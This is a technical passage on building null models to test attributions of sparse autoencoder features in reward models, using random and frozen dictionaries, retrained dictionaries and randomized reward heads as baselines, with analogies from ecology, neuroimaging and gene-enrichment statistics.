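For an SAE, each row of the table is a feature and each column is a response. A 1 means the feature is active on that response. Each row total is a feature's firing count, and each column total is the number of features active on a response. In the running example, the table has 16,384 rows and 4,000 columns. The TopK step sets every column total to 64, so the table contains 256,000 ones, and the other 99.6 per cent of its entries are zeros.

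An obvious null for such a table is to draw 64 features at random for each response. This respects the TopK constraint, but it fixes the column totals and makes the rows equally likely, a combination that gave false alarms in 70 per cent of Gotelli's tests. Under this null, every feature fires on about 16 responses, and two features fire together on an average of 0.06 responses. Two real features that each fire on 2,000 of the 4,000 responses would fire together on about 1,000 by chance. An analyst using this null could report that these features work together when they are merely common.

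Rare features cause the opposite mistake. Two unrelated features that each fire on 16 responses have a 94 per cent chance of never firing together. Similarly, one hawk in the bird data lives on a single island and forms checkerboards with all five other hawks in its genus. Such pairs are not evidence of exclusion, and a null that preserves firing counts allows for them.

If the analyst uses more than the last token and counts a feature as active when it fires anywhere in a response, longer responses will have higher column totals, just as larger islands tend to have more species. Gotelli advised fixing both row and column totals for islands of different sizes, and letting the column (site) totals vary for samples collected with equal effort. One activation per response is an equal-effort sample, but its column totals should still be fixed, because letting them vary would give responses about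 50 to 80 active features, which a TopK SAE with k = 64 cannot produce.

A larger table needs more swaps. Gotelli used 1,000 swaps to move away from the original table before collecting null draws. In the running example, 1,000 swaps would move at most 2,000 of the 256,000 active entries, leaving more than 99 per cent of them in place. The analyst needs several swaps per active entry, or more than a million in total. Picking rows and columns at random would be slow, since only about one attempt in 33,000 would find a block that can be swapped. Picking two active entries and exchanging their columns if both destinations are empty is quicker. If a swap isn't possible, the unchanged table must still count as a step, so that all tables with the right totals remain equally likely.

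A null can test a statistic only if the statistic varies between draws from the null. Gotelli encountered this problem with the variance ratio, which measures how much the number of species differs between sites. The row and column totals completely determine the ratio, so every draw from the null with fixed totals gives the real value. Similarly, the swap cannot test head alignment because it moves activations between responses but leaves every direction d_i and the head vector w_r unchanged, so every w_r·d_i stays the same. Running one null draw and checking whether the statistic changes would catch this error.

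### Loose nulls and tight nulls

A null is too loose if it randomizes more than the relation in the claim. The real data can then differ from the null for reasons unrelated to the claim, as the finch table did. A null is too tight if it holds so much fixed that a real effect survives in every draw. In an extreme case, there are two species and two sites, and each species lives alone on one site. Fixing the totals permits only two arrangements, and both are perfect checkerboards, so the real table wouldn't stand out even if competition had produced it.

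Most disputes fall between these extremes. Take the earlier feature that was more active on the chosen response in 1,080 of 2,000 pairs, a count that coin flips almost never reach. Now suppose that people chose the longer response in 60 per cent of the pairs, and that the feature is more active on the longer response in 70 per cent. If length is the only link between the feature and the choice, the expected share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the chosen response is

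0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

or 1,080 pairs. A null that marks the longer response as chosen with probability 0.6 keeps this link, and its draws will centre exactly on the real count. The feature passes one test decisively and fails the other completely.

The right verdict depends on what the feature represents. If it responds to padding, the coin flips produced a false discovery. If it responds to worked examples, which people like and which also make answers longer, then holding the effect of length fixed removes part of what the claim was about, which is the Narcissus effect again. The counts alone can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to decide whether the claim is "people prefer this content" or "people prefer this content beyond its effect on length".

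Gotelli recommended running several related nulls, because researchers can tell which assumption a result depends on by seeing under which nulls it disappears. Gotelli also acknowledged the danger that researchers would search for the null that gives the answer they want. Naming the main null before looking at the results, and reporting the others beside it, limits that danger.

### A dead salmon and rotated brains

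In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found brain regions whose signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. The salmon was a physical null that held the scanner, the noise and the software fixed and removed any possibility of a mental response.

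This happened because a scan tests many small volumes of tissue at once, and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the easy case, since a correction removes the effect. It also points to harder cases, where an effect is clearly above chance but also appears in a randomized network.

Correcting for the number of tests does not help if each test uses the wrong null. Brain maps are smooth, meaning that neighbouring regions have similar values, and two smooth maps are more likely to match by chance than two maps of independent noise. A null that shuffles the regions one by one destroys this smoothness, so it underestimates how often brain maps match by chance and lets too many matches pass as significant.

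Spin tests solve this by moving the map as one piece. The analyst represents the surface of the cortex as a sphere, rotates one map by a random angle and compares it with the other map, which stays fixed. The rotated map has nearly the same values as before and almost every region keeps its neighbours, but the map no longer lines up with the anatomy.

Rotation has a direct counterpart for head alignment. Suppose an analyst applies one random rotation R to all 16,384 feature directions. Every angle between two features stays the same, and only their relation to the head changes. Because

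(R d_i)·w_r = d_i·(Rᵀ w_r)

rotating the dictionary gives the same alignments as rotating the head the other way. A null that seems to randomize the dictionary therefore tests the head. Drawing each direction independently is a different null, because it also destroys the angles between features. For any single feature, both give the same distribution of alignments. They differ for groups of features, since features that point in similar directions rise and fall together when the dictionary rotates as a whole.

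Tokens in the same response have related activations and share one human label. A dataset of 2,000 response pairs, with 300 tokens per response, has 1.2 million tokens but only 2,000 independent preferences. A null that shuffles labels between tokens will make almost any feature look significant, so the null has to shuffle whole responses or flip whole pairs.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) extended the argument beyond smoothness to recordings of many neurons at once. They generated artificial recordings that match the real ones in their averages and in their correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. A pattern in the whole population is new only if it is stronger in the real recordings than in the artificial ones. Otherwise it is an expected by-product of simpler, known properties. The equivalent for a reward model is synthetic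 activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

### Gene categories and "safety features"

A researcher might label 40 features of a dictionary as safety-related, find that they rank unusually high by preference contrast, and conclude that the reward model's training data favour safety. They could test this by drawing 40 other features at random many times and counting how often those rank as high. Geneticists have long used the same test, but it fails badly when the members of a group behave alike.

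Gene-category enrichment analysis of the brain starts with a map of some property, such as the density of one cell type. The researcher correlates the map with the activity of each gene across brain regions, averages the correlations within gene categories such as "learning", and compares each average with those of random sets of genes. Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, applied this procedure, with the usual correction for multiple tests, to 10,000 maps of random numbers. For reference, they also scrambled each gene's activity independently.

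With scrambled genes, the average category was significant for 0.002 per cent of the random maps. With real genes, the figure rose to 1.5 per cent for mice and 1.0 per cent for humans. These increases, 875-fold and 582-fold, look dramatic because the reference rate was close to zero. The errors were very unevenly spread, and the worst categories were significant for 23 per cent of random maps in mice and 25 per cent in humans. Many of the worst categories were ones a brain researcher would hope to find, such as "learning", which was significant for 20 per cent of the random maps in mice.

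Genes in such a category tend to be active in the same regions. If one of them happens to match a random map, many of the others will match it too, and the category average will be far from zero. A random set of genes has no such shared pattern, so its average stays close to the middle. When m scores have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is larger than for independent scores by a factor of

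√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The same formula applies to features. Suppose that, across preference pairs, the differences in activation of the 40 safety features have an average correlation of 0.3, about the level Fulcher and colleagues measured in the most closely linked gene categories. The factor is then 3.6. A test against random sets of features, meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time, would give them about 58 per cent of the time even if people's choices were coin flips. With a correlation of only 0.05, the rate would be about 25 per cent. Safety features could easily be this correlated, since a refusal often contains an apology, a warning and a mention of the law. The checkerboard swap would not help, because it moves each feature separately and so also breaks up groups of correlated features.

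Fulcher and colleagues recommend keeping the genes fixed and randomizing the map. This tests whether a category matches the real map better than it matches random maps, instead of whether it matches the real map better than random genes do. Of the 14 real maps they tried, nine had significant categories when the null used random genes, one when it used random maps, and none when it used smooth random maps. For the density of one type of brain cell, the p-value for "aerobic respiration" was 0.0000005 with random genes, 0.01 with random maps, and 0.06 with smooth random maps. Researchers have since adopted the method. *Grey matter atrophy signatures and their genetic associations* used 1,000 smooth random maps to test which biological processes accompany brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis.

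The same bias may have affected published work. Fulcher and colleagues surveyed 76 earlier analyses and found that the categories researchers reported most often were those with high false alarm rates. This evidence is only suggestive, because genes for brain function could have real links to many properties of the brain.

Randomizing the map is sometimes the more lenient choice. For the one map that still had significant categories, the density of inhibitory cells in the mouse cortex, 149 categories were significant against random maps and only eight against random genes. That map follows a broad gradient that many genes share, so even random sets of genes match it well. Length could have the same effect in a reward model. If people prefer longer responses and most features fire more in longer responses, most features will have a positive preference contrast. The safety features will then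 easily score higher than they do with shuffled labels, but may score no higher than 40 random features. To support the claim that safety in particular is over-represented, the group has to pass both tests.

### Matching the null to the claim

A workable design starts from a claim stated as a relation between two things, such as a set of features and the human labels. The null randomizes that relation and holds fixed everything else that could produce a high value of the statistic. Gotelli stresses that a null hypothesis only has to treat the data as random with respect to the mechanism under test, so the data can keep other structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar point about neural networks. Researchers can randomize all the weights, a single block of layers or the orientation of the activations, and each choice answers a different question.

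The five claims below are the ones that studies of reward model features most often need to support.

| Claim | Randomize | Keep | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| This dictionary matters: its features explain the score better than other directions would | The feature directions | The model, w_r, the texts, the number of features, k and, where possible, the firing counts | Whether the features mean what their labels suggest, and whether an untrained model would give similar results |
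| This head matters: the features line up with w_r in particular | The direction of w_r | The length of w_r, the activations and the angles between features | Whether human preferences caused the alignment |
| Preferences matter: the features differ between chosen and rejected responses | The chosen and rejected labels, one whole pair at a time | The texts, the pairing, the activations of all features together and, if the claim is about more than length, the link between length and choice | Whether the reward model uses the features at all |
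| Training matters: the model learned the features or their link to the score | The model's weights | The architecture, the scale of the weights, the texts and the procedure for training the SAE | Whether ordinary language training or preference training was responsible |
| The feature is causal: removing it changes the score | Which direction the analyst removes | The texts, the positions and the size of the change to the activation | Whether the effect comes from the concept in the feature's label, and whether it holds on other texts |

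## Replace the dictionary with a random one

If training the dictionary matters, its features should explain a reward model's score better than arbitrary directions would. To test this, an analyst replaces the dictionary with a partly or wholly random one and repeats the attribution.

There are several ways to build such a dictionary. The table orders them roughly by how much they share with a trained one.

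| Dictionary | How to make it | What it preserves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | Draw 4,096 normal random numbers per feature and scale the vector to length one | The number of features and dimensions | Seconds |
| Covariance draws | Draw each vector from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real activations, then scale it | The above, and the tendency of directions to lie where activations vary most | One run of the model over some text |
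| Random rotation | Multiply every learned direction by the same random rotation matrix | All angles between learned features | Minutes at most |
| Frozen decoder | Fix random directions d_i and train the encoder | The SAE training, including a learned rule for when each feature is active | One SAE training run |
| Frozen encoder | Fix a random encoder and train the decoder and any thresholds | The SAE training and learned directions, but no learned rule for when a feature is active | One SAE training run |
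| Soft-frozen decoder | Train everything, but pull back any direction whose cosine with its starting value falls below 0.8 | The SAE training and limited learning of the directions | One SAE training run |
| Another seed | Train normally from different random starting values | Everything except the starting values | One SAE training run |

Training an SAE takes little compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of text in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

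The first three dictionaries have no trained encoder. Head alignment doesn't need one, but the other attribution scores need feature activations. The simplest substitute is to take the dot product of each random direction with the model's activation and keep the 64 largest. This matches k but not the firing counts of individual features. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes this problem in a random dictionary of 131,072 features that all share one activation threshold. On a calibration sample, 11 per cent of the features never fired. A trained SAE avoids this partly by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

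### The largest of 16,384 chance alignments

The isotropic null for head alignment needs no simulation. The cosine between w_r and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.0156. A single feature with a cosine of 0.065 is therefore more than four standard deviations from zero, which looks like very strong evidence of alignment.

The analyst looks at the top of a list of 16,384 features. Among that many normal values, about one will be more than 4.0 standard deviations from zero, and the largest absolute value averages about 4.14 standard deviations. Dividing by 64 gives an expected largest absolute cosine of 0.065, and the tenth largest will be near 0.054. A dictionary with no relation to the head therefore produces a top ten in roughly this range. The largest absolute cosine exceeds 0.073 in only one random dictionary in 20.

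A random rotation gives a similar or slightly lower threshold, because near-copies among the learned features do not count as separate chances. If the 16,384 features formed groups of ten near-copies, the expected maximum would fall from 0.065 to 0.056. In practice, learned directions are mostly spread out. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) compared the cosines between pairs of learned features with those between random vectors and found that high values were only slightly more common among the learned features.

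Both calculations treat all directions alike before comparing them with the head. In real models, activations vary much more along some directions than others, and SAE features tend to lie along the directions that vary most. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of features for personal information, warns that an isotropic direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the region the activations occupy, whereas a learned feature lies within it. If w_r also points into that region, learned features will align with w_r better than isotropic directions do, whatever the features represent.

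Covariance draws allow for this. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the last activation and tr Σ its total variance over all directions. For directions drawn from Σ, the cosine with w_r has a standard deviation of about

√( w_rᵀ Σ w_r / (‖w_r‖² tr Σ) ) = √( Var(r) / (‖w_r‖² tr Σ) )

The two sides are equal because the score is w_r·h plus a constant and therefore has variance w_rᵀ Σ w_r. The fraction under the root is the share of the activations' total variance that lies along w_r. An analyst can compute it from the variance of the scores, the length of w_r and the total variance of the activations.

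If variance is equal in all directions, the share along w_r is 0.024 per cent and the expected largest cosine is 0.065, as before. The expected largest cosine rises to 0.13 if the share is 0.1 per cent, and to 0.29 if it is 0.5 per cent. In the latter case a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable, although the isotropic calculation puts it nearly 13 standard deviations from zero. If the variance along w_r is only a quarter of the average, the expected largest cosine falls to about 0.03. The share along w_r is probably above average in most reward models, but the analyst should measure it. The formula is inaccurate when a handful of directions hold most of the variance, and it is then safer to draw a few hundred random dictionaries and record the largest cosine in each.

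### Good reconstruction without the true features

Directions that beat random draws could still be the wrong ones. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 true directions at random in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, matching the data. A true direction counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The best match in a random dictionary of this size would have a cosine of only about 0.35.

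In the more realistic version, some true features were active on 6 per cent of the inputs and others on only a few per million. The SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

When all true features were equally common, the contrast was even larger. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67 per cent of the variance.

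These results refute the idea that good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They are weaker evidence of how many features an SAE misses in a real model, where features are correlated and nobody knows how many there are. They are mildly encouraging for reward model studies, most of which use TopK, but Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK lost its advantage on real activations.

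### Frozen dictionaries on Gemma and Llama

The main experiment used two ordinary language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained normal, frozen and soft-frozen SAEs on the same activations, with 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and compared them on four measures.

Reconstruction is measured as explained variance, as in the artificial test. For interpretability, a language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to guess which of 100 new texts activate it. The score is the share of correct guesses, so guessing at random gives 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one or five features that best separate texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. It then reports the accuracy of a classifier that uses only those features, where chance is also 0.5.

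Causal editing changes the activations of selected features to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would preserve the other facts but never change the target, so it would score about 0.5.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features. The frozen decoder used covariance draws, and the frozen encoder and soft-frozen decoder started from isotropic directions.

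| Model and dictionary | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemma: frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Gemma: frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemma: soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama, layer 16: trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
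| Llama: frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Llama: frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama: soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

On Gemma, the trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90, and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Some frozen features still had persuasive descriptions, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

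The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single frozen dictionary achieved all three scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over doing nothing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but 0.66 on one-feature probing, and it fell well behind on five-feature probing. Across all models, layers and variants, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three seeds per dictionary.

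Some of the ties also arise because the measures are too coarse to show a difference. On Llama, and on a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing, so a frozen dictionary had almost no room to score lower. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one fixed SAE on Gemma's layer 12 five times with different random seeds, and found that two single scores for one-feature probing had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder scored 0.03 lower on this measure, and Korznikov and colleagues' own test, with three seeds on each side, did not find that gap significant either.

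The frozen results still matter, because 0.69 is a high score for directions that nobody trained. The score is high partly because probing searches 73,728 features for the best one for each property, and with so many candidates some will track the property by luck. An analyst who reports the top features of a reward model runs the same kind of search.

Another reason is that a trained encoder can choose well from a large random set. Suppose an activation in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has no preferred direction, and the encoder picks the 160 of 73,728 random directions that point most nearly its way. Each of them has a cosine with the activation of at least 2.85 standard deviations, and the average squared cosine is about 10/2,304. The 160 squared cosines sum to S = 0.69. Each direction also adds a perpendicular part that acts as noise, so the best weighted sum captures

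S / (1 + S) = 0.69 / 1.69 ≈ 0.41

of the squared length. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.30. Korznikov and colleagues measured 0.43 and 0.27 for frozen decoders with isotropic directions. Those SAEs thus reconstruct about as well as selection from random directions would by itself. The running example has fewer features to choose from and more dimensions to cover, and there the formula gives only 0.12. A frozen dictionary will be a weaker opponent there, unless the activations are concentrated in few directions.

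### Is a soft-frozen dictionary still random?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest results on reconstruction, interpretability and causal editing, so the paper's conclusion depends heavily on whether it counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it does. They calculate that a given true feature direction has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 starting directions. The soft-frozen SAE therefore cannot represent that feature closely, and its good scores must come from combining nearly random directions.

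The bound is correct, but it excludes only close matches. A direction at the limit of the constraint has the form

d_i = 0.8 u_i + 0.6 v_i

where u_i is the random start and v_i is any perpendicular direction of length one. Training chooses v_i freely. If the true feature is perpendicular to the start, as almost all directions nearly are, d_i can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. In 2,304 dimensions that is 29 standard deviations above chance. Every feature in the dictionary has this freedom, and the encoder is free as well.

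Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint, and the results show how much the learned part contributes. The bottom row gives the results for a decoder whose isotropic directions were fixed.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest learned part | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
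| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The scores decline slowly until the last step, when reconstruction and causal editing drop sharply. A small learned part is enough to get most of the causal editing score, and removing it eliminates most of the gain over 0.5. Only the probing score does not depend on whether the directions can change.

The soft-frozen decoder therefore measures how little a dictionary has to learn to do well on a benchmark. It is a poor null for the claim that learned directions matter, because it contains learned directions. It would be especially misleading for head alignment, because a soft-frozen feature can have a cosine of 0.6 with w_r, nine times the largest value expected from 16,384 isotropic directions.

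In the experiment, one ordinary SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.82 after a tenth of its training, close to its final 0.86, while many of its directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary training also relies on small adjustments to random directions. If so, a fair amount of what an analyst infers from a single learned direction, including its alignment with the head, could be left over from the random start.

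### Tests that frozen dictionaries fail

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later version is more cautious. It concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs do this reliably, and it describes the paper as a critique of evaluation methods.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review published in September 2026, accepts this narrower conclusion with two reservations. The frozen dictionaries still have trained biases, thresholds and one trained matrix, so they do not remove everything an SAE learns. The outcome also depends on the task and the layer.

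*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), the review's main counterexample, predates the dispute. It used GPT-2 and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. It tested whether editing two, four or six features could change the model's answer in the same way as replacing the whole activation. SAEs trained on such sentences did much better than SAEs with frozen decoders trained on the same sentences, but SAEs trained on general web text did no better than those with frozen decoders. This result supports learned dictionaries only when their training data suit the task, and most public SAEs are trained on general text. For a reward model, suitable data would be prompts with responses of the kind it scores.

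*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* compared a learned dictionary with a random one at matching terms that mean the same thing across databases and languages. The learned dictionary did clearly better. Under a rule set in advance, the paper's claim would stand only if the learned features were significantly ahead of random ones in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. On three biomedical tasks added later, the learned features led by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1, and the random dictionary did worse than the raw activations. This random dictionary had no trained parts, so it was easier to beat than a frozen decoder.

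The same difference in strength explains why early work was more optimistic. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared learned features with untrained random directions in a small language model and found the learned ones far more interpretable in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer. This is a problem for reward models, because feature contributions add up exactly to the score only in the final layer. Difficulties with automatic descriptions may account for part of the decline, since late features are often easier to understand by their effect on the output.

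### Train the dictionary again

Replacing the dictionary with one trained from another seed tests a different weakness. An attribution should still hold with the new dictionary, because a claim about the reward model shouldn't depend on the SAE's random initialization. The original dictionary doesn't need to outperform the new one, since the two are equally good by every measure used in training.

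*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise their total similarity. It counts a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent between SAEs with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

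Chance matches do not inflate these figures, because in the running example the best partner for a feature in an unrelated random dictionary would have a cosine of about 0.06. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, computes this reference directly by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. Doing so is useful in small networks, where chance cosines are much larger.

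A good description of a feature does not show that the feature will reappear in another SAE. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. The closest feature in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words.

Other studies have found more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 16,384 features and k = 64. These settings match the running example, but GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs when features were matched by decoder direction alone. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. Removing the stable features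 damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The study used this ratio to compensate for how rarely unstable features fire.

The unstable features failed to reappear individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, so they were not pure noise. Because SAEs can divide the same space into different features, a reward attribution can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose one SAE has four perpendicular features and w_r points along the first, giving alignments of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A second SAE may cover the same four dimensions with directions that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every one of the originals. Its alignments could be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. An analyst using the first SAE would report one decisive feature, while an analyst using the second would report four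 moderate ones. None of the features match under the 0.7 rule, even though both dictionaries describe the same relation between the activations and the score. When top features fail to reappear, an analyst can still check whether the space they span reappears.

The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma's activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction and probing scores were already close to the reference's at these smaller sizes. An SAE trained on one preference dataset may therefore score well on the usual measures even though most of its features would change with more data. The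 pairs in the running example contain only 1.2 million tokens.

A match in direction is weaker evidence when the model has also changed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small language models trained from different seeds. At least 98 per cent of the SAE features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, yet predictions about what components do in one model transferred poorly to another. For a reward attribution, the second SAE should use activations from the same reward model. The analyst should repeat the whole attribution with that SAE as well as compare directions.

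### What a reward attribution has to beat

None of these frozen-dictionary experiments involved a reward model. The test would be simple to run on one, because the only output to explain is a single score.

In the running example, the analyst could test how well ten features explain the difference in score between the two responses in each pair. The analyst would use 1,000 pairs to pick the ten features and fit their weights, and the other 1,000 to measure how much of the variance in that difference they explain. The analyst would repeat these steps for each frozen dictionary, picking that dictionary's own best ten features. If the SAE's training included a penalty for failing to preserve the score, as Beigi and colleagues' did, the frozen versions need the same penalty.

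It is essential to select features on one set of pairs and measure the variance they explain on another. With 1,000 pairs, the correlation between an unrelated feature and the score difference has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best ten of 16,384 such features would each appear to explain about 1.4 per cent of the variance on the pairs used to select them, or 14 per cent together, but they would explain none on new pairs.

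A frozen dictionary should have some explanatory power on new pairs, since its features still carry information about the activation and therefore about the score. If activations varied equally in all directions and the features reported their dot products exactly, the ten best-aligned isotropic directions would explain about 3 per cent. Real activations could raise that figure considerably, so the analyst has to measure it. The frozen decoder with covariance draws is the most useful baseline for claims about directions, and the frozen encoder is the most useful for claims about when features are active. The analyst can also report the soft-frozen decoder, but if the trained dictionary performed worse than it, that would not show that the trained directions are arbitrary.

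A reasonable criterion for passing is that all three trained dictionaries, each from a different seed, explain more held-out variance than all three frozen ones of each kind. If training made no difference, the three trained dictionaries would all beat the three frozen ones of a given kind only one time in 20. The test takes nine SAEs, or about 108 hours on one processor at Korznikov and colleagues' settings. The analyst should also say in advance how large a gap would matter, since explaining 41 per cent of the variance when a frozen dictionary explains 40 gives little reason to trust the trained dictionary's feature labels.

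Claims about head alignment need a separate test that compares the largest cosine in the trained dictionary with the largest in each covariance draw. A dictionary with many moderately aligned features could pass the variance test but fail this one. To support a claim about one named feature, the feature, or at least the small space around it, should also reappear with a similar effect on the score when the analyst retrains the SAE.

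## Randomize the reward head

Replacing the dictionary leaves w_r in place. To test whether features line up with this head in particular, the analyst keeps the dictionary and replaces w_r. These are the main replacements, roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest:

1. An equal-norm vector has the same length as w_r and points in a random direction.
2. A variance-matched vector is a random vector rescaled so that its scores vary as much as the real scores on the analyst's data.
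3. A shuffled-preference head learns from coin-flip preferences while the layers below it, called the backbone, stay frozen.
4. A shuffled reward model learns from coin-flip preferences in every layer.
5. An other-target head learns to predict something else from the same activations, such as which response is longer.

### Random vectors

Replacing the reward head with a random vector of equal norm gives the same distribution of alignments as randomly rotating the dictionary, so the earlier thresholds apply, including about 0.065 for the largest of 16,384 cosines. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, treats anything beyond three standard deviations as significant, which in 4,096 dimensions means any cosine above 0.047.

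This baseline is easy to exceed in language models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found that cosines between transformer activations are typically far higher than those between random isotropic vectors. Subtracting one response's activation from another's removes any component that all activations share, but the differences still vary more along some directions than others.

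Variance matching corrects for one consequence of this. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the activations' variance lies along w_r, about 20 times the average share. A random vector of equal length then gives scores with about a twentieth of the variance of the real scores, and its feature contributions will look small for that reason alone. Matching the variance makes the vector 4.5 times longer, which raises the expected largest dot product to 0.29 times the length of w_r, the same as with covariance draws. But rescaling doesn't change cosines, and it still gives every feature the same threshold.

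### Coin-flip preferences

A shuffled-preference head gives each feature its own threshold, because training builds the head out of the activations. Let δ_j be the difference between the activations of the two responses in pair j. Let s_j be +1 or −1, a coin flip that decides which response counts as chosen. The Bradley-Terry loss for a head w on n pairs is

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ_j log σ( s_j w·δ_j )

At w = 0 the model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is −(1/2n) Σ_j s_j δ_j. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

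w₁ = (η/2n) Σ_j s_j δ_j

The flips are independent and average zero, so w₁ also averages zero. Its covariance is

Cov(w₁) = (η²/4n) M, where M = (1/n) Σ_j δ_j δ_jᵀ

M is the covariance of the chosen-minus-rejected differences when coin flips set the labels. The dot product of w₁ with a feature direction d_i therefore has a standard deviation of

(η / 2√n) √( d_iᵀ M d_i )

The expression under the second square root is the variance of the differences along d_i. A feature with ten times the variance has a null spread √10 (about 3.2) times as large, even though the labels contain no preference signal.

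In the running example, the cosine's standard deviation under the shuffled-preference null is 0.016 for a feature with an average share of the variance and 0.049 for a feature with ten times that share. A cosine of 0.10 for the high-variance feature is therefore 6.4 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null but 2.0 under the shuffled-preference null.

The real labels give a first step of the same form, with a dot product of η/2 times the average chosen-minus-rejected difference along d_i. Dividing by the null standard deviation leaves

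√n × (average difference along d_i) / (root-mean-square difference along d_i)

This is almost exactly the paired t-test statistic. So after one step, comparing the head's alignment with that of shuffled-preference heads amounts to testing whether chosen and rejected responses differ along the feature's direction.

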